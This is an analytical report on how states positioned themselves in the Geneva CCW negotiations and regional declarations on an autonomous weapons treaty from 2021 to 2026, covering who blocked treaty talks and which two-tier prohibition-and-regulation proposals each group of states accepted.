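# State positions on an autonomous weapons treaty, 2021 to 2025

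## What were states negotiating, and why did the December 2021 conference fail to start treaty talks?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human intervention. The usual example is the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone from a Turkish manufacturer. Kahn's *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (2021) reports that, according to a UN report that year on the Libyan civil war, a Kargu-2 had probably tracked and targeted fleeing fighters. UN texts mostly use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), but diplomats have disagreed about the word "lethal". India, Israel and Russia wanted to confine the talks to lethal systems. Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports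 that most delegations objected because a weapon can break the law of war without killing anyone.

Governments have held these talks in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that had 125 parties in 2021. Its rules on particular weapons sit in separate protocols, including one on incendiary weapons and one on blinding lasers, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would most naturally have been another protocol. Supporters often cited the 1995 laser protocol. In a briefing paper for the 2021 conference, Human Rights Watch (2021) recalled that states had disagreed then, too, about whether existing law already prohibited the weapon, and that they banned it pre-emptively to make the law clear. The precedent is hopeful but narrow, because a blinding laser is one kind of device with one effect, whereas autonomy is a feature that an army can add to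 a drone, a missile or a ship's gun.

The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so a single party can block a decision by objecting. Human Rights Watch (2022) later added the absence of deadlines to its list of reasons why the forum stalls. A state content with the status quo can therefore block a decision without losing anything, because no deadline forces a choice.

A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all CCW parties, has handled the work since 2017. In 2019 it agreed on 11 guiding principles, under which international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and some human interaction with the machine is necessary for lawful use. These principles added few new obligations for states. The GGE can act only within its mandate, and its 2019 mandate was to clarify, consider and develop "aspects of the normative and operational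 framework", a phrase broad enough to cover either a treaty or a handbook. That mandate ran out in 2021, the year of the CCW's five-yearly review conference. The experts met for 20 days that year, more than in any previous year, to prepare recommendations for the conference.

### Whether existing law was enough

International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. All delegations accepted that these duties apply to autonomous weapons, but they disagreed about whether the duties were sufficient.

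A broad set of states wanted a legally binding instrument. The most organised were the Group of 13. Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay formed the group early in 2021, and Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Palestine had joined by December. Brazil, Chile and Mexico jointly argued for a binding instrument, and Austria did so both alone and in joint papers. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, and the African Group also called for binding rules. In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) backed them too.

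Their legal argument starts from proportionality, which requires an attacker to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. A small change in the facts can change the answer, and Austria, Brazil and the ICRC held that no one can delegate such a judgement to a machine. The Group of 13, which then had ten members, gave the example of surrender, because recognising it can depend on body language and local culture, which sensors would miss. Brazil, Chile and Mexico also pointed to a gap in existing law, which does not mention "meaningful human control", the standard they wanted.

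France, Japan, Russia and the United States said that humanitarian law does not explicitly require human involvement, and that giving some tasks to machines might even improve compliance. The dispute over a treaty was therefore partly about what existing law means. A treaty requiring human control would impose a new limit if the United States is right, but would only spell out an existing one if Austria is right.

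The ICRC argued that the law needs clarifying because, while states interpret it differently, some may build and use weapons that others consider unlawful. This is a persuasive case for clarification but a weaker one for a treaty, because states can clarify the law without binding themselves. Portugal proposed doing so through a non-binding compendium of the rules that apply, "without prejudice" to a later treaty. Several opponents of a treaty took up the idea. Austria replied that academics and civil society had already done that work, and the Philippines called the exercise a "distraction".

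On 2 December 2021 US delegate Josh Dorosin rejected a legally binding instrument outright and told the experts that the best way forward was "a non-binding code of conduct", as NDTV reported. The US case rested on the technology's expected benefits. In an earlier opening statement, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the US delegation had proposed collecting examples of the technology "reducing risks to civilians in military operations". In 2022 it again argued that autonomous features, if used properly, can increase precision and reduce civilian casualties, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring project. That is plausible for some weapons and some targets, but it depends largely on proper use, which treaty supporters wanted the law to define.

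Others thought regulation premature for a different reason. Robert Trager, a political scientist who attended the December talks, told Kahn that governments knew what they were giving up when they banned landmines and cluster munitions, but did not know this about autonomous weapons, which armies had barely deployed. He also doubted that a state would be the first to renounce such weapons if it feared a rival would acquire them. The laser ban is the obvious reply to his first point, since states adopted it before the weapon was in general use, but it does not address his second.

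Russia went further than the United States and opposed any new norms or rules, though it could accept a manual or compendium. India also considered existing law sufficient, and objected that the chair's proposals on legal reviews of new weapons intruded on a national matter. According to the campaign group Article 36, France and Germany accepted much of the structure that treaty supporters proposed but wanted a political outcome first.

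China's position is harder to classify. Bruun lists it among the states that had recommended a binding instrument, while Human Rights Watch found in its briefing paper that China had offered no clear position on whether existing law was adequate. These accounts are compatible, because a government can back a treaty without saying whether existing law is adequate. In a statement after the conference, Human Rights Watch (2021) counted China as favouring new law "on use only", which would not restrict development or production. Kahn reported campaigners' complaint that China defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that much of what it was building would escape the ban. On that evidence, the treaty China supported would have been rather limited.

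Counts of supporters also differ. Human Rights Watch named 40 states in that statement, while Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* put the figure at 68. Forty is well short of half the CCW's membership, and the 40 include Nigeria, which the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists as a signatory that had not yet become a party. Both organisations claim a "majority", which is correct if it counts only the delegations that spoke or if it includes the dozens of countries that endorsed the goal only through a bloc. Under the consensus rule, one state's objection would have been enough to block talks. Bruun lists ten states that warned, in varying degrees, against premature regulation: Australia, France, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States.

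### How the chair's plan came apart

Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, the Belgian ambassador who chaired the GGE, tried to get round the split with a two-stage proposal in his draft report of 22 November. The review conference would first adopt a political declaration that consolidated what the experts had worked out so far, then give the GGE a new mandate to work towards an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems". He left the instrument's legal status open and later urged delegations to embrace "constructive ambiguity". Acheson (2021), in *Good faith and ambition need apply*, a commentary for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, considered the call for negotiations crucial because it would let states start work on an agreement in 2022.

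The experts' last session opened on 2 December, and both parts met immediate objections. India, Turkey and the United States called the declaration premature. They said it went too far, used language the group had never agreed on, and should keep to past consensus such as the guiding principles. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico replied that a text repeating the 2019 principles would misrepresent two years of further work.

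Many delegations liked the chair's proposed mandate, and several wanted it to name a legally binding instrument. The United States wanted a mandate that did not prejudge the outcome, and critics of the draft worried that even the word "instrument" on its own suggested a treaty. Russia rejected the proposal and asked the group to renew the 2019 mandate. In 2023 the CCW's parties accepted the word "instrument" and added "without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* reproduces this wording.

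Three revised drafts followed from 6 to 8 December. By the last draft, delegations had cut the report to a few paragraphs. One of these recorded that the group had considered various proposals and "no consensus was reached". The report contained no recommendation on a future mandate. Pecsteen moved the substantive sections into a chairperson's summary, which he issued on his own responsibility and which did not bind the delegations.

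That left the Sixth Review Conference, held from 13 to 17 December under the French ambassador Yann Hwang, with very little to adopt. Delegations worked out a compromise mandate in private and debated it on 16 December. Acheson (2021), in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate*, reported that nearly every speaker regretted its lack of ambition. Austria warned that such a broad text risked protracted discussion and found "the logic of something being better than nothing" unconvincing. The US delegation answered that disappointment is not failure, and that multilateralism means continuing to work until states reach consensus. Acheson also reported that Russia objected that week even to a mention of the chair's summary.

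The conference adopted the compromise the next day. The GGE was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account existing CCW protocols as one example. It had ten days in 2022 for this, although most delegations had wanted 15 or 20. The mandate no longer included the words "negotiate" and "instrument". An American representative called it "a dream mandate" for all countries because it ruled out no outcome.

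Every existing protocol is legally binding, so the mandate's reference to protocols gave treaty supporters a basis for proposing a new one. Argentina and ten other states used it in 2022 to submit a draft "Protocol VI". But the mandate left every outcome open without requiring any, and in July 2022 the experts could recommend only that they "intensify" the same consideration of proposals.

### Who blocked it

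Published accounts disagree about who was to blame for the conference's failure to start treaty talks. Some authors had a stake in the outcome. Human Rights Watch co-founded Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that campaigns for a treaty and published its first assessment in *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021). Other accounts come from Klare, in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (2022), The Japan Times, and Boulanin, in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, SIPRI's review of the following year.

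| Account | States named | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Bruun | Russia in particular, in the view of many delegations | Obstructing substantial progress in the GGE |
| Boulanin | Russia, with India and Cuba | Opposing most of the GGE's draft text |
| Stop Killer Robots | United States, United Kingdom, India, Russia | Using consensus to block progress towards regulation |
| Human Rights Watch | Russia, United States, India, Israel | Preventing agreement to open treaty negotiations |
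| Klare | Russia and the United States | Impeding binding restrictions |
| The Japan Times | Japan, the United States and others | Blocking any advance towards binding rules |

Separating two failures resolves much of the disagreement. The conference did not open treaty talks, and the experts did not agree even on a modest report. Russia bears most of the blame for the thin report, because it rejected the chair's mandate entirely, while the United States objected to its wording. Boulanin's account also names Cuba, which Human Rights Watch lists among the supporters of new law. This supports the distinction, since it suggests that a state could want a treaty and still oppose the chair's text. Boulanin wrote after the 2022 sessions, when the same three states objected again, and that may have influenced the judgement slightly.

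Had Russia stayed silent, the conference might have adopted a political declaration and a better mandate, but probably not a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States had rejected a binding instrument on the first day of the experts' final session, and India opposed one too. The case against Japan is the weakest. Japan shared the American reading of the law and warned against early regulation, but Bruun does not name it among the states that opposed the declaration or the mandate in December. A Japanese newspaper would also naturally name its own government first.

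On the last day, Switzerland (2021) read out a joint statement for 16 states: itself, ten other European states (Germany, Italy, Austria, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Norway, Sweden and Finland), Brazil, Chile, Mexico, South Africa and New Zealand. They wrote that the consensus practice should not "be abused", and that a state should use it to defend its own position only "responsibly and seldom", after trying everything else. They did not say which states they were criticizing, but Boulanin thinks they meant Russia.

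Only six of the statement's 16 signatories appear among the 40 supporters of new law that Human Rights Watch listed that week. The 16 did not call for a treaty in the statement, and they conceded that consensus had "not necessarily emerged yet" on which weapons to regulate and how. Anger at the use of the veto had therefore spread well beyond the states that wanted a treaty, to governments such as Germany's that had wanted only a political declaration. All 16 promised to keep working in the GGE. Three of them, Brazil, Chile and Mexico, said separately at the close of the conference that they were willing to consider a route outside the CCW.

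## What is the two-tier approach, and which version of it did each group of states accept?

The two-tier approach would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. By the spring of 2024 many governments supported it, according to the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), which collects their written views. That document describes the first tier as weapons that no one could use in accordance with international law. Few governments could object to prohibiting these weapons, because using them is already illegal. Governments disagreed about what else, if anything, belonged in the first tier.

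The legal form of the rules was a separate question from their content. In 2024 France wanted a short list of prohibitions in a binding protocol, while the United States could accept a similar list but not a protocol. A government's support for "a treaty" is therefore weak evidence of how many weapons it would give up.

### What belongs in the first tier

The United States and several allies, including Britain, proposed a narrow version in draft articles for the GGE's March 2023 session. The articles would have prohibited weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and set out precautions for the design and use of the others.

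France's submission of May 2024 is similar in content. It lists four kinds of weapon to prohibit: those that are inherently indiscriminate, those whose effects no one can limit, anticipate or control, those that cause superfluous injury, and those that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". The first three largely restate existing law. The fourth might add something, but few armies want a weapon their commanders can't control. If a commander assigns target selection and engagement to a machine within a set framework, France calls the system "partially" autonomous and would regulate it rather than prohibit it, through legal reviews, training and limits on the mission.

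Germany reached much the same position through its definition of LAWS. It reserved the term for systems that act outside human control, allow no further intervention and can set their own objectives, and it considered all such systems unlawful. The Patriot air-defence missile falls outside this definition even when it fires without human intervention. Germany calls it "automatic" because its targeting algorithms are deterministic, whereas an autonomous system's algorithms calculate probabilities. The distinction is convenient for Germany, which owns Patriots, but it is not obviously sound, since a deterministic program can also select the wrong aircraft.

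In 2021 France and Germany wanted a political outcome first. By 2024 France supported an additional CCW protocol, and Germany supported a legally binding prohibition for the first tier. Finland drew the line between the tiers in nearly the same place but would accept an instrument that was "either politically or legally binding". These governments had moved towards a treaty, but their positions on what it should prohibit had changed little.

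The ICRC wants two prohibitions that go further, one on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and one on autonomous weapons that target people. The second would be new law, since soldiers are lawful targets and humanitarian law does not require a human to select each one. The case for it is mainly ethical. Several governments told the UN that it is wrong to let a machine decide to take a human life, even if the machine chooses correctly.

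Fourteen states, eleven of them from the Group of 13, sponsored a draft Protocol VI that would ban autonomous weapons that no one can use with meaningful human control, including systems whose operation people cannot predict, explain or trace. The ban would cover design, production, possession and transfer as well as use. In a 2023 revision, the sponsors gave regulations, the second tier, their own section and took some of its language from the American articles. Both camps wanted the regulations to limit targets, duration and area.

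China divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" systems. It would consider a legal instrument, modelled on the laser protocol, to prohibit the unacceptable ones, and would ask only for risk mitigation for the others. In a paper for the 2022 GGE, it gave unacceptable systems five characteristics: a lethal payload, no human control at any point in the task, no means of stopping the weapon, killing regardless of circumstances, and an ability to learn beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, the ban would cover almost nothing that an army would buy. China's view of existing law became a little clearer between 2021 and 2024, when it wrote that there was "considerable uncertainty" about whether humanitarian law was adequate.

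Russia, India and Israel still saw little need for a new first tier. Russia accepted human control in principle but wanted each state to choose how to exercise it. India told the UN in 2024 that governments should not stigmatise the technology, which could improve compliance with humanitarian law, and that the GGE should prioritise definitions. It also opposed parallel sets of rules outside the CCW.

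### One munition and two targets

Suppose an army launches a munition that circles over an area for an hour and dives on whatever its sensors match to a stored profile. The profile could be the signal of an air-defence radar, which is roughly how Israel's Harpy has worked since the 1990s, or it could be the shape of a human being. None of the proposals discusses this exact weapon, so the results below are inferences from their terms.

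| Version | Profile of a radar | Profile of a human figure |
|---|---|---|
| United States and allies | Allowed, with precautions | Allowed only where the user can comply with humanitarian law |
| France and Germany | Allowed within limits on time, area and target type | Allowed within the same limits, if lawful use is possible |
| ICRC | Restricted, and prohibited if unpredictable | Prohibited |
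| Draft Protocol VI | Restricted if humans keep meaningful control, otherwise prohibited | Probably prohibited |
| China | Acceptable if humans can stop it | Probably acceptable on the same condition |
| Russia, India and Israel | No new rule | No new rule |

The radar is the easier case because few civilian objects emit the same signal, so the munition will probably hit something military. But during an hour-long search, a column of refugees may stop beside the radar after the commander has weighed the expected harm, so even governments that would allow the weapon accept limits on how long and where it searches.

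A human shape does not show whether someone is a soldier, a farmer or a wounded fighter trying to surrender. Launching the munition over a town would be illegal under every version, including the Russian one. The versions differ on its use along a stretch of front line that civilians have left. Under the American and French tests, what matters is whether the weapon has any lawful use. A commander could argue that this is one, although the munition's inability to recognise surrender would remain a serious problem. The ICRC would prohibit the munition there too. Draft Protocol VI would probably do the same, because its sponsors want a human to judge whether an attack's effects are acceptable, and nobody makes that judgement about the person the munition finds.

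### How the GGE turned the approach into a text

The GGE's 2023 report contains the two tiers in outline. India's submission reproduces the report's conclusions. Weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law "must not be used". For other systems, states should "when necessary" limit the types of target and the operation's duration, area and scale, and train their operators. The group also agreed that "control" is needed to uphold the law, but it left out the words "meaningful" and "human".

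Treaty supporters could treat these conclusions as a minimum to build on. India wanted them to be "a primary focus" of future work, which would have made them closer to a limit on what that work could produce.

In November 2023 the CCW's parties gave the group a wider mandate, to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, 2025). It was the group's first three-year mandate, and the Netherlands told delegations that the parties wanted the work finished before the end of 2025 if possible.

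Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, used a "rolling text", a single draft that he revised as delegations commented. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a version of 26 November 2024, changes during the March session and an updated text of 12 May. In September 2025 delegations were still working on the first box, which describes what counts as an autonomous weapon. The description mattered because neither tier would apply to a weapon outside it. In den Bosch issued revisions on 3 and 4 September and further thoughts on the weapon's "critical functions" on 5 September.

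In den Bosch also wrote a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgement", the word the United States prefers, with "control", the word most treaty supporters want, and "context-appropriate" lets the amount of control vary with the situation. It is a sensible compromise for drafting, but it would not settle much about the munition, because a government could argue that approving the search area an hour earlier was enough control for that context.

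At the September 2025 session, Brazil read out a joint statement for 42 countries. They called the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument" and said they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 44 states submitted the statement as a working paper to the CCW's annual meeting that November, and that 46 had joined either the statement or the working paper by the end of the year. The annual meeting took no action on it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report vol 13 no 5*, delegations skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes.

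By 4 September 2026 the number had reached 76 states, including 70 CCW parties, a majority of the membership. These states had endorsed negotiating on the basis of the text. Some had not explicitly supported a legally binding instrument, and the word "instrument" in the joint statement did not require them to. Automated Decision Research found that, of the 26 countries that spoke most in the March 2026 session, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had declared no position. Opponents were therefore much more prominent in the drafting than a list of supporters would suggest.

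The group adopted its final report by consensus on the last day of its September 2026 session (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026). The report describes LAWS as systems that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention and that may cause death. It excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and timing. Both munitions in the example would therefore count as LAWS.

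Under the report, states should keep such weapons under responsible human command and control, limit their targets, duration and area, and be able to stop them where feasible. They should also take measures against bias in data and against operators' tendency to trust the machine too much. But the ICRC complained that the group had confirmed general principles of humanitarian law without agreeing on the content of prohibitions or restrictions. The text followed the narrow version in content and included neither of the ICRC's two bans, although the one on unpredictable weapons had wide support.

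### The Seventh Review Conference

The group's mandate ended with that report, and the review conference of 16 to 20 November 2026 had to decide what came next. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, had circulated a draft mandate that called for negotiations and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the draft protocol a year earlier.

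The United States proposed a non-binding document in a paper of 4 November. It argued that governments could update such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification, and that no one had shown a need for new legal limits. The first argument is fair because a protocol is slow to amend, though draft Protocol VI included regular reviews to try to address this.

| Mandate | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
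|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Schialer's proposal began the week with the support of a clear majority. Stop Killer Robots' own count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, dates from the conference's midpoint. If all 98 were CCW parties, they would be about three-quarters of the treaty's 128 parties.

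*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the fullest account of what followed. It is openly sympathetic to a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday, and the conference never adopted one. By Thursday evening the operative parts of the mandate were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" was an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" to "protocol". Under another disputed sentence, the protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

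This was close to what France had asked for in 2024, apart from the doubt about legal form. Treaty supporters then conceded on form as well. On Friday night they accepted replacing the protocol with an instrument that would mix binding and non-binding provisions, though delegations would still presume it to be a protocol, and later they dropped that presumption too. At about two on Saturday morning the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

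Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. That is right for legal form, since the concessions on it were meant to win over both, but Russia alone appears to be responsible for the last two changes, which were significant. The phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" expressed the two-tier approach, and without it the mandate no longer commits the group to either tier.

According to 日本時事新聞, the final document as adopted requires the GGE to produce an instrument that sets out how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how states should implement it. The group must also examine whether the law needs codifying and developing. In its 2028 report, it must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group will work by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block that recommendation too.

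日本時事新聞 describes the new mandate as a step forward because it covers the instrument itself, whereas the previous mandate covered only the elements of one. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) is less positive. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, called the result an "empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity but took the majority's support for negotiations as a strong signal.

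The wording supports the critics more than the optimists. Under the compromise mandate of December 2021, the GGE was already to "elaborate, by consensus" a set of "possible measures". Five years of talks changed "possible measures" to "instrument". This is procedural progress and gives treaty supporters a deadline at which to ask for a protocol, but it doesn't assure them of what a protocol would prohibit.

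## What did the Belén, Freetown and Vienna meetings commit states to?

At the end of the 2021 review conference, Brazil, Chile and Mexico said they were willing to consider a route outside the CCW. Treaty supporters had reason to take one because the consensus rule let a single state block them and many states had never joined the convention. Several of those states are small Caribbean countries, and a speaker quoted in InDepthNews' *Caribbean moving against killer robots* (2023) described the aim as bringing them "on board".

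Some campaigners wanted to negotiate the treaty itself elsewhere. In Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch pointed to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which states negotiated outside the UN, and to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which began in the General Assembly. They argued that like-minded states can finish such a text in 15 months or less. A drawback of this faster approach is that states with the weapons may not join, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear treaty. Governments used the 2023 and 2024 meetings to agree on what they wanted and left the negotiating for later.

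### The regional texts

Costa Rica hosted the first meeting near San José on 23 and 24 February 2023. In the Belén Communiqué, delegates from Latin America and the Caribbean pledged to "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation" of a legally binding instrument. According to The Costa Rica News' *Costa Rica agrees on the need to regulate autonomous weapons*, they also agreed to develop common positions, keep working with civil society and academics, and continue discussing recommendations they could promote in the CCW and other forums. These pledges commit states to advocating a treaty but do not limit what they may buy or deploy. Thirteen countries from other regions attended as observers, including Russia and the United States, which had no means of blocking the text at this meeting.

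The Tico Times' *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation* (2023) and Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023) both credit the communiqué to 33 countries, but Scoop's list of participants has only 29 names. The list omits Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Latin America and the Caribbean have exactly 33 sovereign states, so the higher figure looks like a count of the region rather than of the delegations present. Docherty and Wareham write more cautiously that "over 30" states adopted the text. The safe number is 29, and it is unclear whether the other four governments agreed to the communiqué.

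The question soon mattered less for three of the four: Dominica, Grenada and Saint Kitts and Nevis. They are members of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), whose states adopted their own declaration in Port of Spain on 6 September 2023. A photograph published by CARICOM (2023) shows Grenada's UN ambassador at the adoption.

The CARICOM declaration is also the most specific of the regional texts. The others call for "prohibitions and regulations", the two-tier approach, but don't specify what each tier would cover. The Caribbean states said they would prohibit unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons that can use force without meaningful human control, and weapons "designed or employed to apply force against persons", as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023). These are close to the two bans the ICRC wants.

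A month after the Belén conference, heads of state and government at the Ibero-American Summit repeated most of its commitments in their *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023), but called for "negotiation" where the Belén delegates had called for "urgent negotiation". The summit's members include Portugal, which in 2021 had promoted a non-binding compendium as a first step.

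Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a ‘Killer Robots’ Treaty* (2024) lists a 2023 meeting in Luxembourg among the regional conferences. The Philippines held another in Manila later that year, and one of its diplomats then co-moderated a panel in Vienna.

Government representatives from the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) met in Freetown, Sierra Leone, on 17 and 18 April 2024. In ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024), they committed to "support the urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument". They noted the UN Secretary-General's call for such a treaty, but left out his 2026 deadline for concluding it. They also promised to work towards "the emergence of a common regional position", which implies that the region did not yet fully have one, although the African Group had called for binding rules in 2021.

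The delegates' reasons differed from those that dominate the Geneva talks. They feared that autonomous weapons would become easy to copy and trade, and would reach criminal networks, terrorists and other armed groups in a region where arms traffic is already badly regulated. CARICOM's members had similar worries about gangs and border security. A treaty that only regulated how armies use these weapons would do little about these risks. Draft Protocol VI would address them better because it would also ban the transfer of prohibited weapons, though a transfer ban would not stop a group that built its own.

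It is hard to tell which governments support the Freetown communiqué, because it identifies its signatories only as "representatives of ECOWAS Member States". Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in January 2024 that they were leaving the bloc. They remained members for another year, but the communiqué does not show whether they sent representatives. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, also attribute it to "ECOWAS members" without naming them. This is not enough evidence to count all 15 members as individual supporters.

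### What Vienna produced

On 29 and 30 April 2024, less than two weeks after the Freetown meeting, Austria hosted more than 1,000 people in Vienna, including delegates from 144 states. It ran the panels jointly with diplomats from Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, which had hosted regional meetings, and from the Netherlands.

The Vienna conference ended with a chair's summary, which delegates did not negotiate. Its central sentence "affirms our strong commitment" to work urgently for "an international legal instrument to regulate autonomous weapons systems". "Our" could mean Austria, the conference or the states that agreed. Article 36's *Vienna Conference* reports that Austria invited states to associate themselves with the summary's "key points". But neither Article 36 nor Austria (2024), in its later submission to the UN Secretary-General, names any state that accepted.

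The United States, Russia and China all spoke at the Vienna conference, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), but attendance does not show that a state committed to anything. Without a list of the states that did, their number is unknown, and the figure of 144 states measures only interest.

| Text | Who adopted it | Human control | Negotiating forum |
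|---|---|---|---|
| Belén, February 2023 | Latin American and Caribbean states, at least 29 present | "Paramount" to keep it meaningful | None, but mentions the CCW and "other multilateral fora" |
| Port of Spain, September 2023 | CARICOM states | Meaningful control indispensable | None, but encourages work in the General Assembly |
| Freetown, April 2024 | ECOWAS representatives, countries not listed | Meaningful control "critical" for legal and ethical duties | None |
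| Vienna, April 2024 | The Austrian chair | "Must prevail in the use of force" | None in the commitment to a treaty |

The states agreed on human control, but only to a limited extent. The Freetown communiqué mentions "human control" in its preamble but in none of its four commitments. The Vienna summary calls the targeting of people "a most pressing ethical issue", according to Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* (2024). This falls short of the ban that CARICOM's members had endorsed.

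Participants divided more openly over the choice of forum. Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation*, reports that most states represented at Vienna favoured a treaty through the General Assembly, and names twelve: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Egypt, Germany, Mexico, New Zealand, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa and Switzerland. Australia, Britain, Canada, Italy, Japan, Turkey and the United States preferred to stay with the CCW. "Most" is probably too strong, since only 56 delegations spoke from the floor. Klare also describes the first camp as ready to abandon the CCW, but ten of the twelve, all but Egypt and South Africa, joined the September 2025 declaration that they were ready to move towards negotiations "within the CCW". Most of these governments seem to have treated the Assembly as a second route, and perhaps as a way to put pressure on the CCW.

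In October 2024, states could sign a version of the Vienna sentence as a pledge at the 34th International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent. Signatories promised to work for an instrument that would prohibit weapons that cannot be used both lawfully and with meaningful human control, and regulate the others. The RCRC Conference's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* lists meetings "attended/organised" and initiatives "launched/supported" as its indicator of progress, so a government could meet the standard by sending a diplomat to a conference.

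### The voluntary alternatives

On 16 February 2023, a week before the Belén conference, the United States published a proposed political declaration on the military use of artificial intelligence. The State Department described it as a set of "non-legally binding guidelines" on best practice. In the version it released that November, states may use autonomous weapons if they comply with international law and keep them "within a responsible human chain of command and control". Klare names the United States, Britain and several of their allies as the declaration's main backers.

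Also on 16 February, the Netherlands issued a "call to action" at the end of a conference in The Hague it had organised with South Korea. By the Dutch count, 57 countries endorsed it. The call covers military AI in general and warns that armies may fall behind if they adopt the technology too slowly, and may cause accidental harm if they adopt it without enough testing. The Belén and Freetown commitments contain no similar warning about falling behind. Docherty and Wareham objected that both voluntary texts accept the continued development of autonomous weapons as long as it complies with existing rules, and could encourage investment in them.

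The follow-up summit in Seoul in September 2024 offers only limited evidence that a voluntary text attracts states that reject a binding one. Palayer and Bruun report that 63 countries adopted the summit's "Blueprint for Action", but that China, India and Israel attended and declined to join it. The organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

Many treaty supporters saw no conflict between the two tracks. In October 2022, 70 states jointly welcomed the plans for both the Dutch and the Costa Rican conferences, in a statement that Stop Killer Robots' *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems* reproduces. Austria told the UN that the American declaration and the process begun in The Hague were "complementary and valuable", because they dealt with AI and autonomy "in the military field more broadly". This is a fair point, since a treaty on autonomous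 weapons would not cover an army's use of AI to analyse intelligence or suggest targets. Andreas Bilgeri, an Austrian disarmament diplomat, wrote in Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) that the American declaration contributed "practical implementation", though he thought soft law would not stop states from "pushing the boundaries".

The arrangement carried a risk for the treaty's supporters. The United States treated voluntary rules as a substitute for a treaty, and every endorsement of those rules made that option look more respectable.

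### Whether the commitments cost anything

A sceptic can fairly say that governments with no autonomous weapons, and no plans to build any, gave up very little by calling for a ban in the regional texts. Docherty and Wareham name ten states that are investing heavily in military AI to develop such weapons: Australia, Britain, China, India, Iran, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Turkey and the United States. None is in Latin America, the Caribbean or West Africa.

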